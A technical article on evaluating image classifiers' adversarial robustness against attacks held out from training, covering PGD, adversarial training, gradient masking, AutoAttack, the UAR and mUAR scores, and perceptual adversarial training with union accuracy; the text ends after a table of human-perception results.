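# Measuring adversarial robustness against attacks held out from training

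## What a held-out attack is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. A change too slight for a person to notice can turn a classifier's correct answer into a confident wrong one. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly despite such changes. Researchers try to improve it with defences, many of which are special training methods, and measure it by attacking the defended model.

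A defence that works against one kind of attack often fails against another, so the choice of test attack matters. A held-out attack is one that evaluators use to test a defence and keep out of its training and tuning. It is a substitute for an unforeseen attack, which *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines as one that is unknown to the designer of the defence and leaves the image's true label unchanged for a human viewer. The substitute is imperfect because evaluators can only run attacks that somebody has already written.

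### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model sets limits on the attacker. Without limits, an attacker could paste a cat over the dog in a photograph, and a classifier that then answered "cat" would be right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's full internals, from black-box attackers, who can at most query the model or see some of its training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

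The attacker's capabilities fix the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of one input that the threat model allows. For images, most work uses Lp attacks, which limit the size of the pixel changes in some norm. If δ stands for the list of changes, the allowed changes are

$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The distortion size, ε, is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets ε at 8/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker may then change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

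Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value, for a model f and a set of allowed changes Δ, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The term in braces equals 1 when the model gives the altered image x + δ its correct label y, and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if the model gets every allowed version of it right. The expectation averages over images. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea with a loss L, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. They take the largest loss among the allowed versions of each image, then average over images.

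Random testing is a poor way to estimate a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Evaluators therefore search for failures deliberately.

### PGD and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. For an L-infinity limit it runs as follows:

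1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, which brings the image back into the set. This is the projection.
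5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and θ for the model's weights, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

An older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

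$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The trainer approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's task, by running PGD against the current network on each batch of images. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The theorem that justifies this procedure assumes an exact inner maximum and smoother functions than real networks compute, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the loss falls.

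Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 7 PGD steps at ε = 8 on the 255-point scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under the same 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. If training made the loss small for every perturbation in Δ, the set used in training, no attack within Δ could work. They also conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. Both statements apply only to perturbations within Δ.

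### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the model fails on an image, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, since a better search might have found an error. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true value exactly over Lp sets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

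Most defences have no certified lower bound on their accuracy under attack. When a defence does have one, the accuracy measured with attacks is occasionally close to it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a model that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST and has a certified lower bound of 93.32%. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced that to 93.96%, so the true figure is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

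The most common cause of an inflated figure is gradient masking, in which the model offers no useful gradient and PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, in which each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the predictions jump, and the gradient carries almost no information. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 79.28% with one gradient-based attack, the same as the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and 20.44% with an attack that uses random search instead of gradients.

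Masking can also happen by accident. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein divided the raw class scores of one such network by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD began to find errors.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The paper also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense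 of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that the signs do not cover every case.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to make such errors rarer, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is the random search that exposed k-Winners-Take-All. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Applying the same rule to attacks with different perturbation sets gives union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a suite. For 48 of 49 non-random models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under one PGD version and 0.00%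 under the other. Robust accuracy for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is fair support for their conjecture within that one perturbation set.

A fixed ensemble can still miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. The designers of nearly all these defences had already run adaptive tests of their own, but they had often reused an attack written for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

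### Training and testing on the same attack

Even an evaluation without these faults covers only the perturbation set it searches. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who they say perturb the pixels of ads to defeat ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads.

Their source is *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), and its evidence is narrower than that. On live websites, the researchers observed a contest over page code, in which Facebook kept rewriting the markup behind its "Sponsored" label to get past a popular blocker. They created the perturbed ads themselves as a demonstration, and these fooled seven visual ad detectors with a 100% success rate. They argued that retraining on such ads would not solve the problem, because advertisers "can simply regenerate new attacks". A blocker runs on the user's computer, where an advertiser can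 study it at leisure, and retraining takes far more resources than producing a new attack. A developer who trains and tests a blocker on last month's ads may therefore get an excellent score but learn almost nothing about how well it will detect next month's ads.

Training harder against one attack can even reduce robustness to another. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a web summary of the work by Kang and colleagues, describes models trained against L-infinity attacks of increasing size. At first, the models became more robust to both L-infinity and L1 attacks. As the training attacks grew larger still, accuracy under the L-infinity attack stayed about level while accuracy under the L1 attack fell, a loss that an evaluation using only the L-infinity attack would have missed.

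A held-out test measures how far a defence's robustness extends beyond its designers' claim, so it deliberately uses attacks outside the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues hold that breaking a defence's robustness this way is useful research but "not a break of the defense", and Croce and colleagues count testing outside the threat model among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark. Their objection is sound against a critic who calls the defence broken, but it doesn't apply to a test that only measures how far robustness extends.

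### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers call an attack "unseen" or "unforeseen" in at least three situations, and a good result means something different in each.

A held-out attack sometimes differs from the training attack only in its search algorithm and uses the same perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers on FGSM examples with a large ε. FGSM produces a very restricted range of examples, so the networks learned to handle only those and showed no robustness to PGD within the same L-infinity limit. Such a failure shows that the earlier robust accuracy was an overestimate, but not how well the networks handle other kinds of distortion.

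Other papers test with larger distortions of the same type used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3. Distortions above 0.5 per pixel are not a useful test, because they let an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

A held-out attack is most demanding when it uses a new perturbation set. Kang and colleagues took a network trained against L2 attacks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and attacked it with Elastic, which warps the image by shifting pixels along a smooth field. Moving an edge by a few pixels can change many pixel values by large amounts, so a warp that barely affects human recognition may lie far outside the L2 limit. The network appeared to resist Elastic well at small distortion sizes,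 but the robustness gained from L2 training did not carry over at large ones.

The loose vocabulary affects how researchers test defenses. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators not to test only with attacks used in training. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist and, under the heading of diverse attacks, lists further search methods and other magnitudes of the same gradient attack. These attacks satisfy the wording of the rule but do not necessarily introduce a new type of distortion. Held-out tests in the stricter sense change the perturbation set. The benchmark MultiRobustBench later gave a formal notation, the knowledge set, for what a defender knows beforehand.

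### What a held-out test has to settle

Anyone who designs such a test has five decisions to make, and each can change the result.

- Which attacks belong in the suite? They should differ from the training attacks and from one another, and a person should still recognise the altered images.
- How strong should each attack be? Distortion sizes have no common unit, since ε limits pixel changes in one attack and the length of a shift in another. OpenAI found that too narrow a range of sizes can reverse the conclusion.
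- How well does the search work? A weak held-out attack produces the same high accuracy as a robust model.
- How should many results become one score? A mean over attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them, while the worst attack and the union of all attacks expose it.
- What keeps the attacks out of training? Kang and colleagues advise against adversarial training on their six test attacks, but they also published the code, and a designer who has read it can no longer call those attacks unforeseen.

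## The 2019 UAR score: making different attacks comparable

Kang and colleagues developed a procedure that settles most of these questions. They wrote several new attacks, looked for distortion sizes at which different attacks are about equally hard to withstand, and compared each model with one trained on the attack being tested. The resulting score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), covers one attack at a time. A 2020 revision of the paper added mUAR, the mean of the UAR scores for six attacks.

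### Attacks that search over fog, snow and warps

Random fog is not an attack, because nothing steers it towards an error. PGD can steer it only if the fog has a gradient. In a later version of the paper, Kang and colleagues wrote their attacks in one common form:

$$x' = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Here A is a program that applies the distortion to the image x, and δ is the list of numbers that control the distortion. If every operation in A is differentiable, the gradient of the loss can be backpropagated through the classifier and A to δ. PGD then adjusts δ instead of the pixels, and the projection keeps δ within the size limit.

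JPEG compression describes small patches of an image by the strengths of a set of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform) and then rounds those strengths off. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value as it was. The JPEG attack therefore works on the wave strengths before rounding. PGD searches over them directly under the limit

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

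where JPEG stands for the transform alone, and an inverse transform converts the result back into pixels.

Elastic, which Kang and colleagues adapted from an attack published in 2018, optimises a field of shifts. Each position in the image has a horizontal and a vertical shift of at most ε pixels each. A Gaussian filter, 25 pixels wide, smooths the field so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each pixel then takes the colour at its shifted position. That position usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses a weighted average of the surrounding colours. This average changes continuously with the shift, so the attack can compute the gradient it needs to optimise the field.

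Fog starts from the diamond-square algorithm, a graphics routine that fills a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding random values. The attack uses gradient descent to choose those values instead. Snow optimises the brightness of each snowflake. Gabor covers the image with noise made of small striped patches. A program generates this noise from a grid that is mostly zeros, and the attack optimises the nonzero values.

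The L1 attack changes pixels directly but needs another search method, because projecting onto an L1 limit is complicated when pixel values must also stay within their valid range. Kang and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. At each step, it finds the allowed image that would have the highest loss if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. To find that image, the algorithm ranks the pixel values by the size of their gradients and moves the top ones to the end of their range until it reaches the L1 limit.

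The new attacks are hard to optimize. Kang and colleagues write that they are not confident that PGD comes near the worst case for Elastic, Fog, Gabor or Snow, though it usually finds a strong attack.

### Why one distortion size misleads

An evaluator who tested the L2-trained network described earlier with one small warp would report that L2 training protects against warping, and another who used one large warp would report that it does not.

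Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) produced this kind of error on purpose in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, a shorter forerunner of the UAR paper. They tested adversarially trained models with 32 attacks, made up of five types at six or seven sizes each, and then removed the small sizes of L1, JPEG and Elastic and the large sizes of L-infinity and L2. In the reduced results, L1 looked stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG, and training against the other attacks seemed to give almost no robustness to Elastic. The full results contradict both impressions. L1 had looked strong only because its weak versions were missing, and training against other attacks did help against weak Elastic attacks.

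Testing each attack at a wide range of sizes also supports conclusions that do not depend on how the sizes of two attacks correspond. In the same experiments, training against Elastic at size 4 or above generally raised accuracy under Elastic at those sizes and lowered it under every other attack. Rescaling ε for the other attacks would not remove this drop in accuracy. With only one size per attack, an evaluator could not have ruled out poorly matched attack strengths as the explanation.

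### Calibrating the sizes

Kang and colleagues match attacks by how well a trained model can withstand them. For each attack the procedure is as follows:

1. Find a minimum size so small that a model trained against it is about as accurate under attack as an ordinary model is on unaltered images.
2. Double the size repeatedly, and train a new model against the attack at each size.
3. Stop when a trained model's accuracy under attack drops below 25%, or when people can no longer recognise the images.
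4. Test the trained models at every size. The best accuracy that any of them reaches at a given size is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA, for that size.
5. Choose the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of the L-infinity attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The measure of closeness is the sum of the absolute differences.

Evaluators need defended models to find the maximum attack size, because an attack with a large allowance tends to use only a little of it against an undefended network, and the images look almost untouched. An L-infinity attack at size 32 distorts a picture far more when the target network is strongly defended. Evaluators who inspected only attacks on undefended networks would therefore underestimate how much distortion a given size permits. The Elastic attack is an exception because it visibly warps images even against undefended models.

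The model that performs best against attacks of a given size was usually trained with a larger maximum attack size. Each training attack has a random size between zero and the maximum, so a typical training image is distorted less than the maximum allows. ATA therefore takes the best result across all the maximum sizes used in training.

The table below shows the calibrated values that Kang, Sun and colleagues published with their code for the eight attacks in the revised study. They apply to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet-100 photographs. Each cell shows the ATA as a percentage, followed by the distortion size in brackets. The last column shows the sum of the ATA values in each row.

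| Attack | Smallest size | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Largest size | Sum of ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) | 362.8 |
| L2 | 85.0 (150) | 83.5 (300) | 79.6 (600) | 72.6 (1200) | 59.1 (2400) | 19.9 (4800) | 399.7 |
| L1 | 84.4 (9562.5) | 82.7 (19125) | 76.3 (76500) | 68.9 (153000) | 56.4 (306000) | 36.1 (612000) | 404.8 |
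| JPEG | 85.0 (0.0625) | 83.2 (0.125) | 79.3 (0.25) | 72.8 (0.5) | 34.8 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 356.2 |
| Elastic | 85.9 (0.25) | 83.2 (0.5) | 78.1 (2) | 75.6 (4) | 57.0 (8) | 22.5 (16) | 402.3 |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2048) | 67.9 (4096) | 64.7 (8192) | 449.6 |
| Gabor | 84.0 (6.25) | 79.8 (12.5) | 79.8 (25) | 66.2 (400) | 44.7 (800) | 14.6 (1600) | 369.1 |
| Snow | 84.0 (0.0625) | 81.1 (0.125) | 77.7 (0.25) | 65.6 (2) | 59.5 (4) | 41.2 (8) | 409.1 |

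Some rows have gaps because of step 5. Gabor goes from 25 to 400 because the three sizes in between fitted the L-infinity values less well.

The attacks are closely matched in strength at small sizes but not at large ones. At the smallest size, all eight ATA values lie between 84.0 and 85.9, while at the largest they range from 1.1 for JPEG to 64.7 for Fog. Doubling the L-infinity size from 16 to 32 lowers its ATA by 27 points, while doubling the Fog size from 4096 to 8192 lowers its ATA by about 3. Under the stopping rule, Fog's sizes seem to have ended where people could no longer make out the object, since trained models were still well above 25%. If so, no size allowed by that rule could have made Fog as hard for a trained model as L-infinity at 32.

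Calibration by ATA also equates attacks only in how difficult they are for a model trained on them. Two attacks with equal ATA values may differ in how much they affect a human viewer.

### From accuracies to UAR and mUAR

UAR divides a model's average accuracy over the six sizes by the average ATA. For an attack A and a model M,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

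Suppose a classifier scores 80, 70, 40, 20, 5 and 0% under Elastic at the six sizes. These invented accuracies add up to 215, and the ATA values for Elastic to 402.3. The UAR is therefore 100 × 215/402.3, or 53.4, although the classifier's mean accuracy is only 35.8%. Kang and colleagues explain that a UAR near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence designed with knowledge of the attack.

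The revision then averages over the six attacks left when L-infinity and L2, the usual training attacks, are set aside:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M),\quad A\in\{L_1,\ \text{JPEG},\ \text{Elastic},\ \text{Fog},\ \text{Snow},\ \text{Gabor}\}.$$

The choice of attacks matters as much as the formula. In the first version of the paper, Kang and colleagues computed the correlation between UAR scores for each pair of attacks, leaving out models trained on either one. Scores on the three Lp attacks were highly correlated, so running a second Lp attack adds little. Scores on Fog, Gabor and Snow were also correlated, even though the images look nothing alike. The first version therefore recommended starting with only four attacks: L1, a variant of JPEG with an L2 limit, Elastic and Fog. mUAR includes Fog, Gabor and Snow, so half its weight goes to a group that behaved partly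 like one attack. The correlations are rough because each was computed from only seven models.

### The experiment and its results

The revised study covers 48 adversarially trained models, one for each of the eight attacks at each of its six sizes. All are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The training program made new attacked images with 10 search steps, or 30 for Elastic, and updated the network only on these images.

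Kang and colleagues tested with targeted attacks of 200 steps. For each image, the attack pushed the network towards one of the 99 wrong classes, chosen at random. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a specific one, so these accuracies are probably higher than they would have been under untargeted attacks. The ATA values also come from targeted attacks, so the ratio may cancel part of the difference.

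Training against L-infinity at size 32 gave a UAR of 88.1 on the L-infinity attack, which corresponds to a mean accuracy of about 53% over the six L-infinity sizes, by the values in the table. The model would have looked close to the reference if it had been evaluated with that attack alone. Its mUAR was only 31.8, meaning that it reached less than a third of the reference accuracy on attacks it had not trained on.

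The best L2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7. Comparing this with 31.8 does not isolate the effect of the norm, because 50.7 is the best score in its group, while 31.8 is the score of the most heavily trained model in another. A fairer test in the earlier paper by Kang and colleagues also supports L2 training. They paired L-infinity models trained at distortion sizes 1 to 16 with L2 models trained at sizes 300 to 4800. In these pairs, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

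A model with an mUAR of 50.7 is still far from robust. If its accuracy relative to ATA were the same on all six attacks, its mean accuracy would be about 34%. In the first version of the paper, no model achieved a high UAR on Fog without training on it.

An obvious remedy is joint adversarial training, which trains a network against two attacks at once. At each step, the program attacks the image in both ways and updates the network on the version with the greater loss. Training jointly against L-infinity and L2 gave an mUAR of 50.9, only 0.2 above the best model trained on L2 alone. Joint training worked less well for pairs of attacks that differ more. Kang and colleagues trained a network jointly against L-infinity at size 8 and Elastic at size 4, and it reached about 90% accuracy on its training images under both attacks. On new images, its accuracy was 35% under L-infinity and 74% under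 Elastic. A second run that differed only in its random starting point got 47% and 44%. Networks trained on one of these attacks alone had reached 74% and 76%. The joint networks had overfitted, learning features of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. A larger network, ResNet-101, raised the joint accuracies by only a few points.

AugMix, which trains a network on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, also improved robustness without any adversarial training. It raised mUAR to 23.2, from 13.2 for a plain ResNet-50, but this was small compared with the gain from L2 training.

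Kang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other random seeds and ran the attacks again with 50 steps instead of 200. The results changed little, but a much longer or different search might still succeed where these attacks failed. The paper mentions work by Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman, in which an L-infinity-trained model looked robust to L2 attacks until they ran a million PGD steps. If such cases are common, robustness transfers between attacks even less than the scores suggest.

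### Problems with the normalisation

Dividing by ATA corrects for some attacks being harder than others for any model, though the correction depends on the quality of the reference used. Without this correction, 40% accuracy under the strongest Fog attack and 40% under the strongest L-infinity attack would count the same, although a model trained on Fog reaches 64.7% and one trained on L-infinity only 12.9%.

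Kang and colleagues recommend using the ResNet-50 ATA values even for defences built on other networks, so that every score has the same denominator. This gives an advantage to networks that are better at recognising ordinary photographs. A network that scored 95% under the three weakest L-infinity attacks and zero under the rest would have a UAR of 79, while one that matched the ATA values under the same three attacks and scored zero under the rest would get 67. The 12-point difference reflects general recognition ability, and neither network has any robustness to strong attacks. Comparisons between defences on the same network do not have this problem.

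ATA also depends on how well adversarial training worked. It is the best result among the models one group trained, and a better training method would raise it. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues had difficulty training against L1 and L2 at larger sizes and left those runs out. The ATA of 1.1 for JPEG at size 2 could mean that no classifier can withstand the attack, or only that this training method failed. Either way, the low ATA makes the denominator smaller, which raises every model's UAR on JPEG.

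A score above 100 is therefore ambiguous. It means that the model did better than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which Kang and colleagues expected few defences to do on a held-out attack, but the reason might be a defence that generalises remarkably well, a stronger network or a weak reference. A classifier that never made an error would have a UAR of 168 on JPEG and 133 on Fog, so mUAR averages scores with different maximums.

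The ratio of sums gives easy sizes most of the weight. For L-infinity, the three smallest sizes make up 67% of the denominator and the largest makes up under 4%, so a model can lose all robustness at the largest size with little change in its score. Averaging the six per-size ratios would weight the sizes equally but make the score unstable. With JPEG at size 2, a model with 11% accuracy would have ten times the ATA, which would add 167 points to the average but adds only about 3 to the ratio of sums. The published formula is safer, but a reader should check the accuracies at each size before concluding that a model withstands strong attacks.

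The largest practical obstacle is the compute needed to add an attack. Once an attack has ATA values, scoring a new defence takes six evaluations of about one GPU-hour each, or 36 GPU-hours for the whole mUAR. But adversarial training takes Kang and colleagues at least 192 GPU-hours per model. Training models for just six sizes would therefore take more than 1,100 GPU-hours, and they chose Gabor's six sizes from a range of nine, which would take over 1,700. Kang and colleagues supply scripts that compute the ATA values and select the sizes, but the models must be trained first. An evaluator who invents an attack therefore cannot quickly place it on the UAR scale, although new attacks are the most useful for a held-out test.

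Even without calibration, evaluation time limits what benchmarks cover. Kang and colleagues released nineteen attacks with the 2023 version of their benchmark but based its main score, UA2, on eight of them to keep evaluation fast. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that more efficient evaluation would help researchers benchmark new defences. MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio still compares models with trained reference models. The 2023 benchmark dropped this comparison, and UA2 is a plain mean of accuracies, with one fixed distortion size for each attack.

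## The 2021 perceptual tests: average accuracy against union accuracy

mUAR and UA2 are both averages over attacks, so neither shows whether different attacks break the same images or different ones. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a paper published in its final form in 2021, gave two summaries for each model: its union accuracy and its mean accuracy over attacks that it had not trained on. The two sometimes disagree about which defence is better.

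The defence they proposed is perceptual adversarial training, or PAT. It keeps the min-max scheme of ordinary adversarial training but replaces the Lp limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. To compute LPIPS, a program feeds both images to a neural network, collects the outputs of several internal layers, and normalises them into one long list of numbers, φ(x), for each image. The distance is

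$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

The PAT-self version measures the distance with the network being trained, while PAT-AlexNet uses AlexNet, a separate, older image network.

### Mean, worst-attack and union accuracy

Suppose a suite has n attacks, and a model's robust accuracy under attack i is aᵢ. Mean accuracy is the average of these n numbers, and worst-attack accuracy is the smallest of them. Union accuracy is the fraction of images the model classifies correctly under all n attacks, so it can't generally be computed from these n numbers alone.

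The invented example below has ten images, three attacks and three defences. The middle columns list, by number, the images that each defence gets wrong.

| Defence | Wrong under L2 | Wrong under warping | Wrong under recolouring | Mean | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
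| C | none | none | 1 to 9 | 70% | 10% | 10% |

A and B have the same accuracy under every attack, so they also have the same mean and worst-attack accuracy. But an attacker who can pick a different attack for each image defeats A on three images and B on nine. C has the same union accuracy as B, but in C's case this is because it has no defence against recolouring.

The individual accuracies still put limits on the union accuracy, U. An image that survives every attack also survives attack i, so U cannot exceed any aᵢ. For the lower limit, note that attack i breaks a share 1 − aᵢ of the images. The total damage is greatest when no image falls to two attacks, and it then equals the sum of these shares. Therefore

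$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)\Big)\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min_i a_i.$$

Defence A reaches the upper limit. Defence B reaches the lower one, since 1 − (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.1. With several strong attacks, the lower limit falls to zero and is uninformative. Readers cannot work out union accuracy from a table of accuracies, so evaluators need to record the result for each image.

### The results on held-out attacks

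Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack under L-infinity and L2 limits, StAdv, which warps the image, and ReColorAdv, which changes its colours. On ImageNet-100 they added the JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues. PAT uses none of these attacks in training. They also ran two new attacks that search within an LPIPS limit, Perceptual PGD (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), but left both out of the union.

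The table shows the main ImageNet-100 results in percent. The mean over all five attacks was calculated for this report from the individual accuracies. The other figures are as published. "All, at random" means the training program randomly picked one of the five attacks at each step.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Mean of five | Unseen mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
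| L-infinity | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 31.5 | 12.3 |
| All, at random | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 32.0 | – | 0.9 |
| PAT-self | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 32.5 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 25.5 |

PAT-self beats L2 training by about 7 points on mean accuracy across the five attacks and by 20 points on union accuracy. The L2-trained model has 22.8% accuracy against its worst attack, and the other attacks break enough additional images to lower its union accuracy to 12.3%. PAT-self has 37.7% accuracy against its worst attack and 32.5% against the union, so the other attacks mostly break images that the worst attack already breaks.

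The unseen mean is harder to compare across rows than the union accuracy, because it covers different attacks in different rows, while the union column covers the same five attacks throughout. The unseen mean leaves out each model's own training attack, as intended, but the published figures suggest that it also treats LPA inconsistently. For the models trained on a single attack, the published average can be reproduced only by including LPA, which reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to about zero. For the PAT models, it can be reproduced only by leaving LPA out, presumably because PAT trains on a faster version of LPA. On the four attacks that neither model trained on, the L2-trained model averages 39.2% and PAT-self 48.6%, so PAT-self leads by 9 points instead of the 15 in the published column.

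On CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet had a union accuracy of 27.8%, while no model trained on a single attack got above 4.6%. In the same experiment, two networks trained on all four test attacks, one minimising the average loss over the attacks and the other the largest loss. The first had slightly higher mean accuracy, 41.2% against 40.0%, but the second had higher union accuracy, 21.4% against 14.7%. PAT-self, which trained on none of the four attacks, had a union accuracy of 21.9%.

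Union accuracy was also more sensitive to the distance limit used in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered PAT-AlexNet's limit from 1.0 to 0.7, its mean accuracy against unseen attacks fell by 3 points and its union accuracy fell by 11.

These results are weaker evidence about unforeseen attacks than the word "unseen" suggests. LPA also succeeded on nearly every ImageNet-100 image where the L2 or StAdv attack succeeded, so the LPIPS limit seems to cover much of what those attacks can do. PAT may succeed because its perturbation set is wide enough to include several known attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues also set the CIFAR-10 training limits after measuring how far the test attacks move an image in LPIPS distance, so the attacks had some influence on tuning even though they were absent from training. Still, the average test attack on CIFAR-10 was 76% larger in LPIPS distance than PAT-self's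 training limit, so some of the robustness extended beyond that limit.

### Setting attack sizes by what people notice

The attack sizes for ImageNet-100 came from a study of human viewers, an alternative to calibration by ATA. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. One was a photograph and the other was an attacked version of it, made against a network trained to resist that attack. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. As a check, it included pairs of identical images, and workers called only 4.1% of these different.

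Laidlaw and colleagues tried each attack at small, medium and large sizes and used the medium sizes in the main test. The table compares how often people noticed these attacks with how often a network trained on the same attack failed.

| Attack | Medium size | Pairs judged different | Error rate of a network trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 1200 | 12% | 59.0% |
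| JPEG | 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
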